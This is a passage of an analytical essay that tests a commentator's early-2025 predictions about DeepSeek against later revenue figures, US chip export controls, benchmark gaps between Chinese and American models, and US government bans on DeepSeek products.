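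Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a more technical answer in a February interview. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that investors had pictured AI as pre-training followed by simple use of the finished model. He said that teaching a model to reason takes a lot of additional computing. Nvidia had already pointed out that running such models also needs many chips, and R1's long chains of reasoning illustrate this.

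Huang sells chips and Nadella rents out computing power, so both had reason to calm investors. But Nvidia's shares had recovered most of the loss by the time Huang's interview appeared on 21 February.

### The figures in late 2026

Nvidia's sales since then support the two men's view. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, put the company's latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter when R1 came out. Bertrand never forecast a fall in Nvidia's sales, but he did say that DeepSeek had undermined the case for massive data centres. The companies that build them have since bought far more chips than before.

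The OpenAI and Anthropic figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The DeepSeek figure is a quarter of the annualized revenue given in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

| Company | Latest quarterly revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion |
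| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |
| DeepSeek | About $0.25 billion | Not public |

OpenAI's revenue growth contradicts the idea that a free rival would take its customers away. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI now brings in more revenue in a quarter than it did in all of 2024. Bertrand thought the company would have to choose between cutting prices and building better models. It did both, and Bloomberg, which Dina cites, credited the new models and "aggressive price cuts" with much of the latest growth.

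OpenAI's losses are better evidence for Bertrand. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in one quarter, while revenue grew by almost half. The loss fell from 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent, but the company has yet to show that it can earn a return on its spending on computing, and Bertrand may still turn out to be right on that question.

DeepSeek is not the main cause of OpenAI's trouble, though. Anthropic, which also keeps its best models closed, overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue this year, although its lead looks larger than it is because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic came close to breaking even on its operations. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's stock market filing, the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If large data centres do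 become a liability, Anthropic will suffer along with OpenAI. For now, its results suggest that customers will pay for a closed model they think is better.

American companies have been slow to buy from DeepSeek. *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending. About 0.3 percent of the firms in Ramp's index paid DeepSeek in January 2025. By April 2026 the share was 0.1 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for Anthropic and 32.3 percent for OpenAI. These figures are broadly consistent with what Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, said on the day of the crash, that no major American company would build its AI on DeepSeek.

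However, Ramp counts payments, so it misses firms that download the weights and run them on their own machines, which is the kind of use Bertrand had in mind. DeepSeek also topped Ramp's June list of the software suppliers gaining new customers fastest, and in July *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) described American companies that had switched to save money. Fast growth is easier from a low starting point, so this is a sign of pressure on prices rather than of a new standard.

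DeepSeek's own accounts show how it makes money, a question Bertrand brushed aside. In *DeepSeek's annualised revenue passes $1 billion*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Zhang (2026) reported that almost all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, while the chatbot is free and carries no advertising. In the first seven months of 2026, its gross margin on API sales was 82.9 percent, higher than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though this figure excludes the cost of training new models.

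In August DeepSeek raised its API prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level. Liang told investors that customers had stayed, and DeepSeek's prices remain among the lowest for large models. If the model were simply a commodity, as Bertrand expected, customers should have moved to cheaper hosts of the same weights, but many evidently prefer to pay DeepSeek to run it. Liang also said DeepSeek's smaller models ran well on gaming chips and could handle most everyday tasks, which gives some support to Bertrand's idea of AI on home computers. But DeepSeek is interested in those chips because they could let it serve more paying customers from its own data centres.

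## Did US chip restrictions backfire, and was this a turning point?

Bertrand argued in the GoTranscript interview that a shortage of money and chips had forced Chinese companies to build more efficient models, while American companies grew complacent. The shortage probably did push DeepSeek to become more efficient. But the restrictions backfired only if they left China with better AI than it would otherwise have had, and most of the evidence suggests that they held China back.

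### Money and talent

In July 2024, when a Chinese business publication asked Liang about DeepSeek's fundraising, he replied that money had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in the translation by Schneider and colleagues. He thought Chinese companies in general had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. His account contradicts Bertrand on funding but supports him on chips.

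Liang did share some of Bertrand's scepticism about big budgets. If more investment always produced more innovation, he said, large companies would already have a monopoly on it.

The claim that American companies had stopped trying to save money is harder to support. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, cites small models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that these companies were also constantly working on efficiency. OpenAI had been selling a small model, GPT-4o mini, for $0.15 per million input tokens since July 2024. That was about a quarter of R1's price, though GPT-4o mini was much weaker.

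Bertrand also suggested that China's limits on pay in finance had pushed talented graduates towards AI. This doesn't fit the dates well, because Liang had bought chips and founded DeepSeek before the crackdown. By May 2024 the company had released V2, which already had the compressed memory that later made V3 cheap to run, and Liang said a team had spent months getting that design to work. He described his researchers as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities. Lower pay in finance might redirect such people, so the limits could have helped DeepSeek recruit later.

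### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The United States restricted Nvidia's chips one group at a time, and DeepSeek or its parent company bought some of them while they were still legal.

| Nvidia chip | Calculating speed | End of sales to China | DeepSeek's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About a third of an H100's | October 2022 | High-Flyer had 10,000 by then |
| H100 | – | October 2022 | Disputed |
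| H800 | Same as an H100's | October 2023 | Trained V3 |
| H20 | About a seventh of an H100's | April 2025, but allowed again that summer | Probably owned some |

The H800 was only partly restricted. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, described it to a congressional committee as a degraded H100, while RAND wrote that it matched the H100's performance. Both are partly right, because only the links between chips were slower than the H100's. According to RAND, the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of the 2022 rules but took until October 2023 to correct it.

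The ban on new sales also let Chinese companies keep the chips they already had. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after H800 sales ended. If the department had acted at once, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, which Nvidia designed for the stricter rules. Based on calculating speed alone, a training run that took less than two months on 2,048 H800s would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s.

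January 2025 was therefore too early to judge the controls by their results. Alexandr Wang made a similar point in the clip the hosts played for Bertrand, saying he expected the controls to limit DeepSeek from then on.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Several commentators agreed with Bertrand. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that companies with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it well. Engineers who could not solve a problem by adding more chips had to look for better methods, so controls intended to slow China's progress might be speeding it up.

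Some of DeepSeek's engineering directly supports this argument. Its engineers wrote special software to work around the H800's slow links, and a company with H100s would have had less need for it. But this work mostly made up for the slow links. The methods that saved computing on any chip, such as mixture of experts, had less to do with the restrictions. Liang said DeepSeek studied new designs, including its compressed memory, to build stronger models "with limited resources", which is Bertrand's explanation. But he also said the compressed memory began with a young researcher's personal interest.

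Scarcity also cannot explain why DeepSeek did so much better than other Chinese companies, since they all faced the same controls. Liang said the large Chinese companies had much higher costs than his own, and his interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two due to weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two due to learning less from their data. He said this 21 months after the first controls, so by his estimate scarcity had not yet made Chinese AI more efficient than American AI.

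Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2025) wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" and that its cost was about what one should expect as training became cheaper everywhere. He said it performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older, in a passage Kowatek quotes in *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*.

RAND reports that, over twelve years, better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a model released seven to ten months after its rivals should need about half as much computing as they did. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only $20 million, the low end of Amodei's estimate, V3 cost less than a third as much. By this rough estimate, the general trend explains a large part of the saving. Scarcity, skill and any difference in quality between the two models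 could account for the rest.

### Did the controls slow China down?

Controls can make a company more efficient and still slow it down. If a shortage leads a company to get twice as much work out of each chip but leaves it with a quarter of the chips, it can do only half as much work as before.

A RAND commentary argued against the claim that the controls had backfired, saying that a laboratory with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements and has less computing power to apply them to. It added that if scarcity produced better AI, small start-ups would be in the lead, rather than companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips.

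The most convincing evidence comes from Liang, who said the chip bans were his company's main problem. He had an interest in seeing them lifted, but he said this to a Chinese publication six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous in Washington.

Amodei went further, arguing that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. A company can smuggle or stockpile thousands of chips, but millions would be much harder. If China could not get them, he wrote, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such AI, at least for a time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Fortune that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI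 ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, agreed with much of the essay but objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. A reader replied that these countries might still lack the chips to run the stolen models on a useful scale. If so, the controls would limit how widely China could use advanced AI even if they could not keep it from getting the models.

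The controls may still backfire in the longer term by encouraging China to make its own chips. Brookings predicted that China would inevitably learn to produce leading chips and then have both efficient methods and plenty of computing power. DeepSeek has moved some way toward using Chinese chips. For V4, its 2026 model, it worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon and did not give Nvidia or AMD the usual early access, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to adapt its models to Huawei's chips.

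But software that runs on Chinese chips is useful only if China can make enough good ones. In early 2025 RAND judged Huawei's chips uncompetitive. The company's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while leading manufacturers were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted components for it in breach of the rules. V4 suggests Huawei has improved, but it doesn't show how many chips the company can produce.

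### How far behind are Chinese models?

Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Bertrand's comparison with the arrival of the personal computer also implied that an era was ending. If R1 was a turning point in that sense, Chinese models should since have kept up with American ones or overtaken them. The table below gives release dates for models that are directly comparable, and estimates for the others of how long American companies had already been at the same level.

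| DeepSeek model | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days after o1-preview | Release dates |
| V3, 26 December 2024 | 7 to 10 months | Amodei's estimate |
| R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days after o1, 130 days after o1-preview | Release dates |
| V4, 24 April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's estimate |
| V4, 24 April 2026 | About 8 months | US government tests |

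None of the estimates for V4 fits Bertrand's phrase "days or weeks", and he does not appear to have revisited the claim. Even in January 2025, OpenAI was a step ahead, having announced o3 a month before R1 came out.

Amodei said R1 arrived so quickly because training models to reason was a new technique. Companies had spent little on it, so several could produce a good reasoning model at about the same time. He called this a temporary "crossover point", in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and expected it to end as companies spent more. V4's longer delay matches his prediction, though one model is limited evidence.

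The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested V4 on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, cybersecurity and software engineering. Two of the benchmarks used unpublished questions, so their answers could not have leaked into V4's training data. This makes the result more reliable than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months (Roy, *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*). However, CAISI isn't neutral either, because it belongs to the department that runs the export controls.

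CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026), published three days after the release, Trivium China doubted that V4 clearly beat its Chinese rivals. By then DeepSeek had strong competition at home. In November 2025 CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model at the time.

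DeepSeek's price advantage had also narrowed since January 2025, when R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that offered the best value among those it considered. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above.

The gap may have shrunk again since then. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that early outside tests gave more support for its value for money than for a clear lead in ability. The model costs $0.15 per million input tokens outside peak hours, about a quarter of what R1 cost, and can take in a million tokens at once. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes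 Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), an October update made the model faster and its answers shorter. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the best American models remain ahead.

In January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said R1 showed that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. DeepSeek had built on open work such as Llama, and everyone could now build on DeepSeek's. LeCun had a stake in this interpretation because Meta was the main American company publishing open-weight models.

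His forecast has not come true either, since the strongest models are still closed. But the best open models, as of late 2026, are Chinese. When R1 came out, developers who wanted an open model usually started with Llama. By November 2025 CAISI was describing a growing number of Chinese companies at the forefront of open-weight models worldwide. If R1 marked a turning point, it was in open models. LeCun was right that anyone can build on these models, but he treated the rise of open models and the rise of China as alternatives, and they have largely happened together.

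### New American restrictions

The US government has since acted against DeepSeek's products as well as its supply of chips. In October 2026 it published a Department of Homeland Security order that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The department warned that the models might send sensitive data to China or contain malware, according to Reuters' *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices.

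*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the order, dated 24 July, exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. This matters for Bertrand's forecast that DeepSeek's free model would become the standard on which others built. An American company can run the model on its own servers without sending any data to China, but it cannot sell the resulting product to these agencies. Private customers can still buy it.

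The controls on chips, by contrast, have loosened in one respect. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China. Brookings had also pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies could often get around the controls by using computing power in other countries.

In January 2025 Bertrand cited DeepSeek as a reason to doubt the value of massive data centres. Global Times reported in October that DeepSeek had doubled the target for its second funding round to about $15 billion, mainly for computing power, and was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that analysts expected the company to list its shares soon.
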